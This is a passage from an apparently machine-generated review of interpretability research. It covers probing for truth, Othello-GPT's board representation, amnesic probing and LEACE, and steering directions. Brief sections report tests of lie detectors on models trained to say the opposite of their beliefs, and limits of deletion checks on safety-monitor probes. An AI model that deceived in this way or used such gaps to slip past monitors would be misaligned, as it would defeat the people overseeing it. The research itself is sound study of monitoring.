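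Sampling error from using only 50 examples per direction is too small to explain a cosine near zero. For Qwen, the science direction was 9 times as long as the typical standard deviation in one dimension, so its squared length is 81 in those units. With 1,536 dimensions, the expected squared error is 1,536/50, or about 31. If the variance is spread evenly, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about (81 − 31)/81, or 0.62.

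A low cosine doesn't always mean that transfer fails, though. The science direction also had a cosine below 0.16 with one computed from biology questions, yet it raised Qwen's biology score by 20.4 points, while the biology direction didn't raise it at all. The biology direction was probably poor because it was computed from at most 30 examples. If correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to deny a popular myth, the gain there could come from a direction that picked up the wording of a denial rather than truth. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would test how well wording alone separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

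### Truth or what most people would say

If a direction still separates true from false statements on new topics, in new phrasings and under negation, then a topic, a sentence template or the word "not" can't explain its success. That is good evidence that the model encodes something close to truth for simple, uncontroversial statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model encodes truth or common belief, because nearly everyone agrees with the statements they labelled true.

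Researchers can separate truth from popular opinion in the same way they separate truth from wording, by adding statements for which the two differ. These include true statements that most people doubt, such as "Bananas are berries", and false ones that many accept, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon". If a direction ranks many statements of the first kind above many of the second, it can't be tracking popular opinion.

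Logic can also occasionally help distinguish truth from majority opinion, because majority opinion can be logically inconsistent. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most of them accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". Logic may not distinguish truth from the beliefs of a single well-informed person, since those can be consistent.

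The direction might still track what an encyclopedia would say, or what the person who labelled the data believes. The labeller's beliefs match every label by construction, so no test on labels from human judgement can rule out that second possibility. Other labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a computer can confirm that 4,817 × 6,203 is 29,879,851, and probably nobody has ever held a view on it. Success on such statements would be evidence that the direction tracks more than human opinion, but only for arithmetic. Extending that conclusion to history or medicine requires the same direction to work in all three subjects, and the poor transfer between tasks gives reason to doubt that it does.

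A lie detector also has to track what the model believes, even when the model is wrong. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read hidden states had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

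## The board position inside a model trained on Othello moves

A short program can compute the position in a board game from the list of moves, whereas no program can compute what a language model believes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this in *Emergent World Representations* to ask whether a model trained only to continue lists of Othello moves also computes the board position.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. If a row reads empty, white, black, Black can play on the empty square and turn the white disc black. If the middle disc is black, that row doesn't make the move legal. The list of moves shows directly which squares are filled,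 but because a disc can change colour many times, finding out who owns each square means working through all the flips.

The model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where players can place discs. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

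### Two probes that disagreed

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to say whether it was empty, black or white. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones with an extra layer. They also probed a network with random weights and a second model trained on games from human championships. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers, in percent:

| | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
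|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, for an error rate of 23.5%. The linear probe's error rate of 20.4% is only slightly better, so the probe had learned little about colour.

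The nonlinear probe was almost always right. A probe with an extra layer might compute some of the flips itself, but the extra layer barely helped on the random network, so the trained model must have done most of the computation. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Why no direction can carry the colour

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that led to a different explanation. On odd-numbered moves, it responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next square along a diagonal. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same squares with the colours swapped. Black normally plays the odd moves and White the even ones, so in both cases the neuron was responding to an opponent's disc followed by one of the player's own.

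A move in Othello is legal if a straight line runs from an empty square through the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. This rule is the same for both colours, so a model that predicts moves for both sides needs only one set of patterns if it stores whether each disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, but two if it stores whether each disc is black or white.

To see what this does to a linear probe, take one filled square. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Suppose the model has a direction for each:

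| Player to move | Disc | $m$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | white | −1 | 1 |
| White | white | 1 | −1 |

A black disc has $m = 1$ and $s = 1$ on Black's turn, and $m = -1$ and $s = -1$ on White's. A linear probe computes $w_1 m + w_2 s + b$ and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. Its scores for a black disc on the two turns are $w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b$, which add up to $2b$. Its scores for a white disc on the two turns also add up to $2b$. The probe can't get all four cases right, because $2b$ would have to be both positive and negative.

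More data doesn't help a linear probe. If the four cases are equally common, ordinary training sets both weights to zero and gives every disc a 50% chance of being black. The mean difference between black and white discs is also zero. A nonlinear probe can succeed by combining the two values, because their product $m \cdot s$ gives the colour. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did something like this.

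The linear probe's failure was therefore good evidence that the model had no direction for "black", but poor evidence that it had no linear representation of the board.

The same arithmetic applies to the statements about Paris and Cairo in the previous section, where truth is the product of whether the names match and whether the wording is affirmative. If a model represented only those two properties, a linear probe could not read truth from it. A linear probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements is therefore more impressive, because the model must have already combined the two properties.

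### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the model that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and changed only the probe's labels, marking each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. At the best layer, a linear probe with these labels was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe with colour labels and 98.7% for a nonlinear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board with these labels, even in a model with a single layer.

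Nanda and colleagues' baseline doesn't show whether the new labels are simply easier to predict. Their probe on a random network scored about 35%, less than it would have scored by always answering "empty", so the probe was probably poorly fitted.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a better comparison. Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that records who placed each disc but ignores flips. They scored 80% with colour labels and 81% with the new ones, so the summary predicts both sets of labels about equally well. Garg then used conditional probing, with that summary as the baseline. Adding the hidden states lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.1 points with colour labels but raised it by 18 points with the new ones. The probe must therefore be reading the effect of the flips, which the model had to compute.

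Researchers can also adapt Nanda's first test to look for such false negatives elsewhere. Before changing any labels, Nanda trained one colour probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both were highly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. A researcher who suspects that a condition reverses a property's sign can split the examples by that condition, fit a probe to each part and compare the directions.

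Nanda and colleagues draw a wider lesson about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine finding a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. So whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which property the researcher chose to label.

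### Editing the board

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states. They chose a position and one disc to flip, then used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state of the latest move until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. They did this at the fourth layer and every later one, because unedited layers would bring back information about the old position.

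If the model uses this information, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues took as many of the model's most likely moves as there were legal ones, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 means about six wrong moves per 100 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen those boards in training, so it must be able to apply something like the rules to an unfamiliar position.

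Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with addition. To flip a disc, they added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer. To remove a disc, which never happens in a real game, they added the "empty" direction. These are the average numbers of errors:

| | No edit | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
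| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also reports near-perfect edits with directions from linear probes.

These experiments compare the edited model with the unedited one, not with a model pushed equally far in a random direction. Lacking that control would be a serious gap if success meant only that some behaviour became more common, as it does in many steering experiments. Here, the model must produce a particular set of moves that the rules determine in advance, and a push that merely disrupted it would be very unlikely to achieve that. The error count misses one weakness because it uses only the ranking of the moves. In Nanda's early tests, which edited a single layer, newly legal moves tended to get lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along.

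The model's weights offer further support for the "empty" direction. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first layer's attention adds to later hidden states when a square has been played. The cosine between this addition and the probe's "empty" direction for that square averaged −0.86, so the model represents "not empty" by adding a vector that points nearly opposite to the direction the probe found.

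### One board or many local rules?

Accurate probes and successful edits show that the model stores the board and uses it, but not how the model computes it. A transformer with eight layers can't carry out 60 board updates in sequence, one after each move, as an ordinary program would. The neuron that Nanda noticed handles one pattern on one diagonal, and other researchers have found many more neurons of this kind. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) cites earlier work that describes the model's computations as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

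The model doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found positions where all the legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and simpler cues may be enough. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. But edits after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts. Cao, Hindupur and Ba found in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves also rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58.

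A collection of local rules could still add up to a consistent board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this without probes, by checking whether a model allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same position. The model trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the model trained on championship games essentially never did. When the paper replaced 10% of each model's moves with other legal ones, the random-game model still completed a legal game 97% of the time, but the championship model did so only 5% of the time. Yet a nonlinear probe had read over 90% of squares correctly from the championship model, so a fairly accurate probe is weak evidence of a consistent board.

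*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. The researchers fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets with made-up labels that depended only on the board position, then checked whether the models gave the same answer for different games that reached the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.708. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes but still implied the right legal moves. The paper concludes that the models often recover "enough of" the board to find those moves. However, these models were weaker than Li and colleagues' model, and their top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time. The fine-tuning test also measures what a model learns easily, which can differ from what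 it already represents.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned very similar board features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and its owner as separate concepts and finds that the directions for different squares share structure. The stored board may therefore be more orderly than the rules the model uses to compute it. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games with different starting boards and rules for legal moves and flips, so researchers can study models that have to learn more than one game.

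### What Othello has that danger and honesty lack

The evidence for the "mine" and "yours" directions is strong largely because Othello has exact rules. A program can label every square in millions of positions without error, so there are no human raters whose opinions a probe might track instead. The rules also determine exactly which legal moves the model should predict after an edit.

Danger has neither advantage, because people disagree about how dangerous a wolf is, and no rule determines which words a model should write if its hidden states represented the wolf as slightly more dangerous. Labels for honesty depend on what the model believes, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

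A language model also benefits less from representing concepts like danger precisely. Othello-GPT's only task is to predict legal moves, and the board is all it needs for that. Nanda estimates that two directions for each of the 64 squares take up 128 of the model's 512 dimensions, and expects language models to use that much of their capacity only when it improves their predictions enough. The Othello result shows that a model can learn a linear representation of the state behind its data, but not that language models have learned one for danger.

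False negatives are also harder to recognise in language, because there is no complete list of the conditions that might reverse a sign. For example, a guard dog threatens a burglar but protects the family that owns it. If a model represented danger relative to the character whose viewpoint a sentence takes, a probe trained on "dangerous" and "safe" could fail just as the colour probe did. A researcher could test this by fitting separate probes to sentences from the burglar's viewpoint and the family's, but would have to suspect that viewpoint matters before knowing to try it.

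## Removing a direction to see whether the model needs it

To find out whether a language model uses a property such as tense, researchers remove it from the hidden states and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They use this test because language has no equivalent of the Othello rules to determine what a model should write after an edit.

A probe's accuracy can't replace this test, because probes can detect properties that a model's task never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained some models on 69,652 pairs of past-tense sentences and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one design, a probe for tense scored 82.8% on the past-tense model and 82.9% on the comparison model, where guessing gives 50%. The probe still scored 63.1% and 63.8% when the models started from random word vectors, so pretrained word vectors don't explain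 all of its accuracy.

They also built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states kept less of this irrelevant information, so models may keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

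An explanation of a model's output is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output. The explanation "the model relied on tense" can be faithful only if the output depends on tense. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested dependence by deleting a property from BERT's final hidden states and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. For the deletion they used iterative nullspace projection, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a property with two values, it works like this:

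1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and scale its weight vector $w$ to length 1.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along $w$, which gives $h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on the results, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label.

The first probe can no longer detect the property after the second step, because $w \cdot h' = w\cdot h - (w \cdot h)(w\cdot w) = 0$. The method is named after the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors on which its weights give zero. The method repeats the step because a new probe can often detect the property along another direction. When a property has many values, a probe has one weight vector for each, so a single round can remove dozens of directions.

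Any large deletion does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. They tested BERT, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94% because its input included the word it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
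| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the starts and ends of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information from the model's representations didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the two phrase boundaries show that a probe can easily detect a property that makes no difference to the model's output.

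That finding applies to BERT's last layer, when the word is visible. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as they are in BERT's training. Deleting information about where phrases start and end then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Deleting it from middle layers also did some damage. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry them to the last one.

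The kind of damage that removing a direction causes can be as informative as the amount. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from BERT's representations of hidden words, its accuracy at predicting those words fell from 82% to 17% for words like "the" and "a", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", which is the kind of mistake a model should make without part-of-speech information.

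A second control gives the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrains the output layer. If word prediction recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so deleting grammatical relations must have removed other information too. This control is lenient, because the labels can help even an intact model. For example, restoring the broad parts of speech raised accuracy to 97.3%, higher than before the deletion.

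### Fewer directions, less damage

Deleting 738 directions out of 768 leaves very little of a hidden state. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three of the properties. They compared iterative nullspace projection with two methods that delete only the differences between the average hidden states of the classes. These are the accuracies of word prediction after each deletion:

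| | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, same number | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Class averages (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, same number | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE (41, 45 and 12 directions) | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, same number | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

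For two of the properties, iterative projection did less damage than random deletion, so the comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses them. It could hardly have given any, because 779 random directions fill a 768-dimensional space, so the control removed everything. With the other two methods, deleting the property did more damage than random deletion, which was almost harmless. BERT does depend on grammatical relations, but removing them lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, far less than the 87 points the original experiment had suggested.

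The smaller deletions are enough because of a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023). Linear probes trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. One half of the theorem follows from the fact that a linear probe's average score over a class's examples equals its score on their average hidden state. If the class averages are the same, the probe gives every class the same average score, and the usual losses penalise any variation around it.

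For a property with two values, deleting the direction of the mean difference makes the two classes' averages equal in one step, but deleting the direction of a probe's weights usually doesn't. Suppose the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the variance within each class is 1 for the first number and 4 for the second. The best linear probe relies mostly on the less noisy first number, with weights proportional to (4, 1). Deleting that direction reduces the distance between the averages from 2.83 to 1.46, so a new probe can still partly separate the classes. Deleting the mean-difference direction, (1, 1), reduces the distance to zero.

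Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found the same thing in practice in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They removed gender from GloVe vectors with one deletion along the mean difference, while iterative projection needed 10 to 15 rounds. The extra rounds affected the rest of the space in much the same way as random deletions did.

LEACE goes further and changes the hidden states as little as possible. With two classes, its formula reduces to

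$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot d}\,d$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $d$ is the mean difference and $w$ holds the weights of a least-squares probe. The probe determines how much to subtract, and the mean difference determines the direction of the subtraction.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to larger models. Deleting a property from one layer may have little effect if later layers can rebuild it from the surrounding words, so they removed part-of-speech information from the input of every layer in turn. The prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the averages, but makes larger changes, raised it to 3.24. Both results show that LLaMA depends on part-of-speech information, but a researcher using only the older method would have greatly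 overestimated how much.

### What linear deletion leaves behind

Later layers of a transformer aren't linear, so they may still use information that no linear probe can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can keep some information about a property when examples with and without it have the same average score. Suppose ten examples have the property, nine scoring 1 and one scoring −9, and ten lack it, nine scoring −1 and one scoring 9. Both groups average 0, so ordinary training would give this score no weight. Yet a random example with the property outscores a random one without it 81% of the time, an AUROC of 0.81.

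If a model's output doesn't change after a linear deletion, the model may still be using information about the property that the deletion left behind. If accuracy drops, that may not mean the model uses the property, because the deletion also removes anything that varies with it. Elazar and colleagues warn that their probes may rely on such correlated features. Deleting random directions for comparison doesn't control for this, because they are unlikely to match the correlated features either.

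### Refitting the probe

Many researchers delete only one probe direction and judge from the change in the model's accuracy whether the model needs it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the hidden states after the deletion to check whether the property the first probe detected was really gone.

The main experiments used transformers, recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba, a design that updates a running state as it reads. Apart from some controls, all the models had four layers and 128 numbers per hidden state. The tasks included tracking how deeply brackets are nested, combining a series of permutations, and parity, which means determining at each point in a string of 0s and 1s whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

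A probe for bracket depth in the transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 before the deletion, and a refitted probe had the same accuracy afterwards. For parity in Mamba's last layer, the accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 trained models, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

Jiang explains the problem with two numbers. Suppose a property $y$ is stored twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves

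$$h' = (0, y)$$

After the deletion, the old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. If the rest of the model uses the first number, its accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still available. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on $y$. Neither result shows what the model would do without $y$, because the second number still contains it.

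The parity task is a clear case of the second kind. The probed property is the answer the model has to give, so the model must depend on it. Yet Jiang reports that deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. An appendix gives larger drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so deleting a single direction may have a larger effect than the main text suggests.

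Jiang's argument is weaker when the drop in accuracy is large. If deleting a direction does far more damage than deleting random ones, the output depends on something in that direction. On the bracket task, one deletion reduced the transformer's accuracy by about a third. This is evidence that the model uses something in that direction, though it doesn't establish that the model would fail without any information about depth.

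### Deleting the whole readable subspace

Jiang then deleted directions with iterative nullspace projection, up to a limit, and compared the damage with that from a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. To compare tasks with different chances of guessing right, Jiang used the relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

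If a parity model's accuracy falls from 99% to 64%, and guessing gives 50%, the model has lost 35 of its 49 points above chance, a relative drop of 0.71.

For parity and permutations in the small models, deleting the readable subspace caused a drop of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting random subspaces caused a drop of at most 0.04. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity, Pythia with 160 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million. Deleting the readable subspace caused a drop of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while deleting random subspaces caused a drop of less than 0.03 in both. The models relied on the property for most of the task, even though it had looked unnecessary when Jiang deleted only one direction.

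The deletion was often incomplete in the pretrained models. It reduced probes to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and a fresh probe could still score about 0.54 on parity for Pythia and 0.64 for Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds, but they may be inflated, because deleting up to 256 directions can also remove useful information unrelated to parity. Deleting a random subspace controls for the number of directions but not for how much the hidden states vary along them, which Jiang matched only for single directions. Restoring the correct labels, as Elazar and colleagues did, would have been a useful further check.

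On the bracket task, removing the readable subspace lowered Pythia's performance by 0.92, but removing a random subspace also lowered it by 0.42, because 256 directions are a third of the model's hidden state. Jiang recommends comparing small models after 32 deletions, before random deletion does too much damage. Removing 32 readable directions lowered the small transformer's performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

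The results also varied widely between training runs. Pythia's drop on parity had a standard deviation of 0.35 across four runs. In one run of the small Mamba model, 23 deletions brought a fresh probe for parity down to 0.514, near chance, but the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information.

All of these tasks are small and artificial, and the property is the answer itself. Because the correct result is known, the tasks are good for catching a test that wrongly reports that the model doesn't use the property. They are less informative about properties such as danger or deception, which a model might use only sometimes and alongside many others.

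### The most readable layer

The layer with the most accurate probe is not always the layer where removing the probe's direction most affects the model. On the bracket task, Jiang found that Pythia's probe was most accurate in the last of its 12 layers, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in the eighth. Performance fell by 30% there, compared with 19% in the last layer. Mamba's probe was also most accurate in the last layer, where deletion reduced performance by less than 1%, compared with 46% in the 20th of its 24 layers.

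These figures come from deleting a single direction, so they show where the output is most sensitive to that direction. By Jiang's own argument, they don't test whether the model needs the property. The two layers also differed only on the bracket task. On parity, Pythia's peaks were both in the last layer, and the deletion had no clear effect in any layer of Mamba.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT using a more complete deletion method. Removing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11, although earlier work had found this information easiest to read in earlier layers. When they used iterative projection instead, the damage peaked in layer 6. The choice of deletion method can therefore change which layer looks important.

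### One deletion as a check on safety probes

A 2026 forum proposal would make single-direction deletion a standard check for probes that monitor AI systems. A direction for a behaviour such as refusing requests would have to detect the behaviour, change it when added to the hidden states, and reduce it when deleted. In the tests behind the proposal, some directions passed the first two checks but failed the third. Under the proposal, this result means that the model wasn't using the direction.

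That conclusion can hold for the direction but not for the property. In Jiang's example, a model that reads the second copy of $y$ needs $y$ but doesn't use the probe's direction. So even if deleting a direction doesn't change the output, the model may still rely on a representation of the behaviour, and another linear direction in the layer may work. A monitor may also still be useful, since it can detect a behaviour from a copy that the output doesn't depend on.

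The proposal is better justified when it deletes a mean difference. Jiang tested only the weights of trained probes. In the example of $h = (y, y)$, the mean difference points along (1, 1), and deleting it leaves (0, 0), so no copy of $y$ remains for a new probe to find. Belrose and colleagues' theorem shows that, for any property with two values, deleting the mean difference prevents ordinary linear probes from recovering that property, at least on the examples used to compute it. If the behaviour persists after this deletion, that is evidence that the model doesn't need the linearly readable information in that layer.

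But a mean difference can also contain a confound, such as the length of the requests. The proposal therefore corrects the direction for the main variation within each class. The corrected direction is generally no longer the mean difference, so deleting it can leave the property readable, and Jiang's objection applies again.

Jiang is right that after removing a direction, researchers should refit the probe before concluding anything about need, which takes one extra probe. If the refitted probe still works, a larger drop in performance than removing random directions causes supports only the claim that the output depends on that direction. That may be enough for someone who wants to suppress a behaviour. If the refitted probe fails, the researcher can start to ask whether the model needs the property, but must use deletions small enough that random deletions of the same size do little harm.

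How much it matters whether a model uses the information depends on the purpose. Erk and Apidianaki could set that question aside because they were writing for linguists and cognitive scientists. A linguist who asks whether BERT has learned where phrases begin can accept a well-controlled probe as evidence, even though deleting that information from the last layer made no difference. But that probe alone doesn't justify citing phrase boundaries to explain why BERT chose a particular word.

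## Reading a concept and steering by it

Removing a direction tests whether a model's output depends on it. Steering adds the direction instead and tests whether the output changes as researchers expect. Even if adding a "truth" direction makes a model favour true answers, projecting onto that direction may not detect truth well, because the direction that detects a concept best can differ from the direction along which the concept varies. Either kind of direction can also steer a model for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

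### The best detector and the mean difference

Suppose each review, positive or negative, gives a hidden state with two numbers. Positive reviews average 1 higher than negative ones on the first number and the same on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, each number has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so when one is above its group average, the other usually is too.

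Judged by the first number alone, the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart. If the numbers follow bell curves, that gives an AUROC of 0.76. The second number doesn't differ between the groups, but it reveals much of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number leaves the averages 1 apart and reduces the variance to

$$1 + 0.8^2 - 2\times 0.8\times 0.8 = 0.36$$

The standard deviation is now 0.6, the averages are 1.67 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.88. No other direction does better. In general, the best detector for groups like these is the mean difference $d$ multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within the groups:

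$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}d = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

So the best detector puts a large negative weight on a number whose average is the same in both groups. Statisticians call such a number a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same kind of two-feature example to test methods that explain classifiers.

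Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers that a linear model's weights may not show where a signal is. If one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, the best detector of the brain signal subtracts the second reading from the first. Both electrodes therefore get equally large weights, and a surgeon who took the weights as a map of the signal could cut in the wrong place.

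To fix this, they multiply the detector by the covariance matrix. In the example, this gives (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which again points along the mean difference. The conversion can't remove a confound that the mean difference already contains, such as length.

Whether the detector or the mean difference steers better depends on how the rest of the model uses the hidden states. Scaled to length 1, the detector is (0.78, −0.62), so a push along it raises the first number by only 0.78 and lowers the second, although the two normally rise together. If the later layers respond only to the first number, the mean difference steers better. But if they subtract 0.8 times the second number from the first, a push of length 1 along the detector raises their result by 1.28, compared with 1 for the mean difference.

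### From detector to mean difference in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how much the direction ignores the covariance. In the two-number example, the formula gives (1, −0.8) at $\lambda = 0$, (1, −0.4) at $\lambda = 1$, and nearly (1, 0) at $\lambda = 100$. Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of the average variance per dimension, so that a given value means the same thing in every model.

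The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the researchers used answers from TruthfulQA and measured how much steering raised the true answer's log probability relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

A direction can appear to steer well merely because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering.

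Detection was best near $\lambda = 1$ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between $\lambda = 10$ and $\lambda = 316$, much closer to the mean difference. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = 1$ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect:

| | Original texts | Matched texts |
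|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
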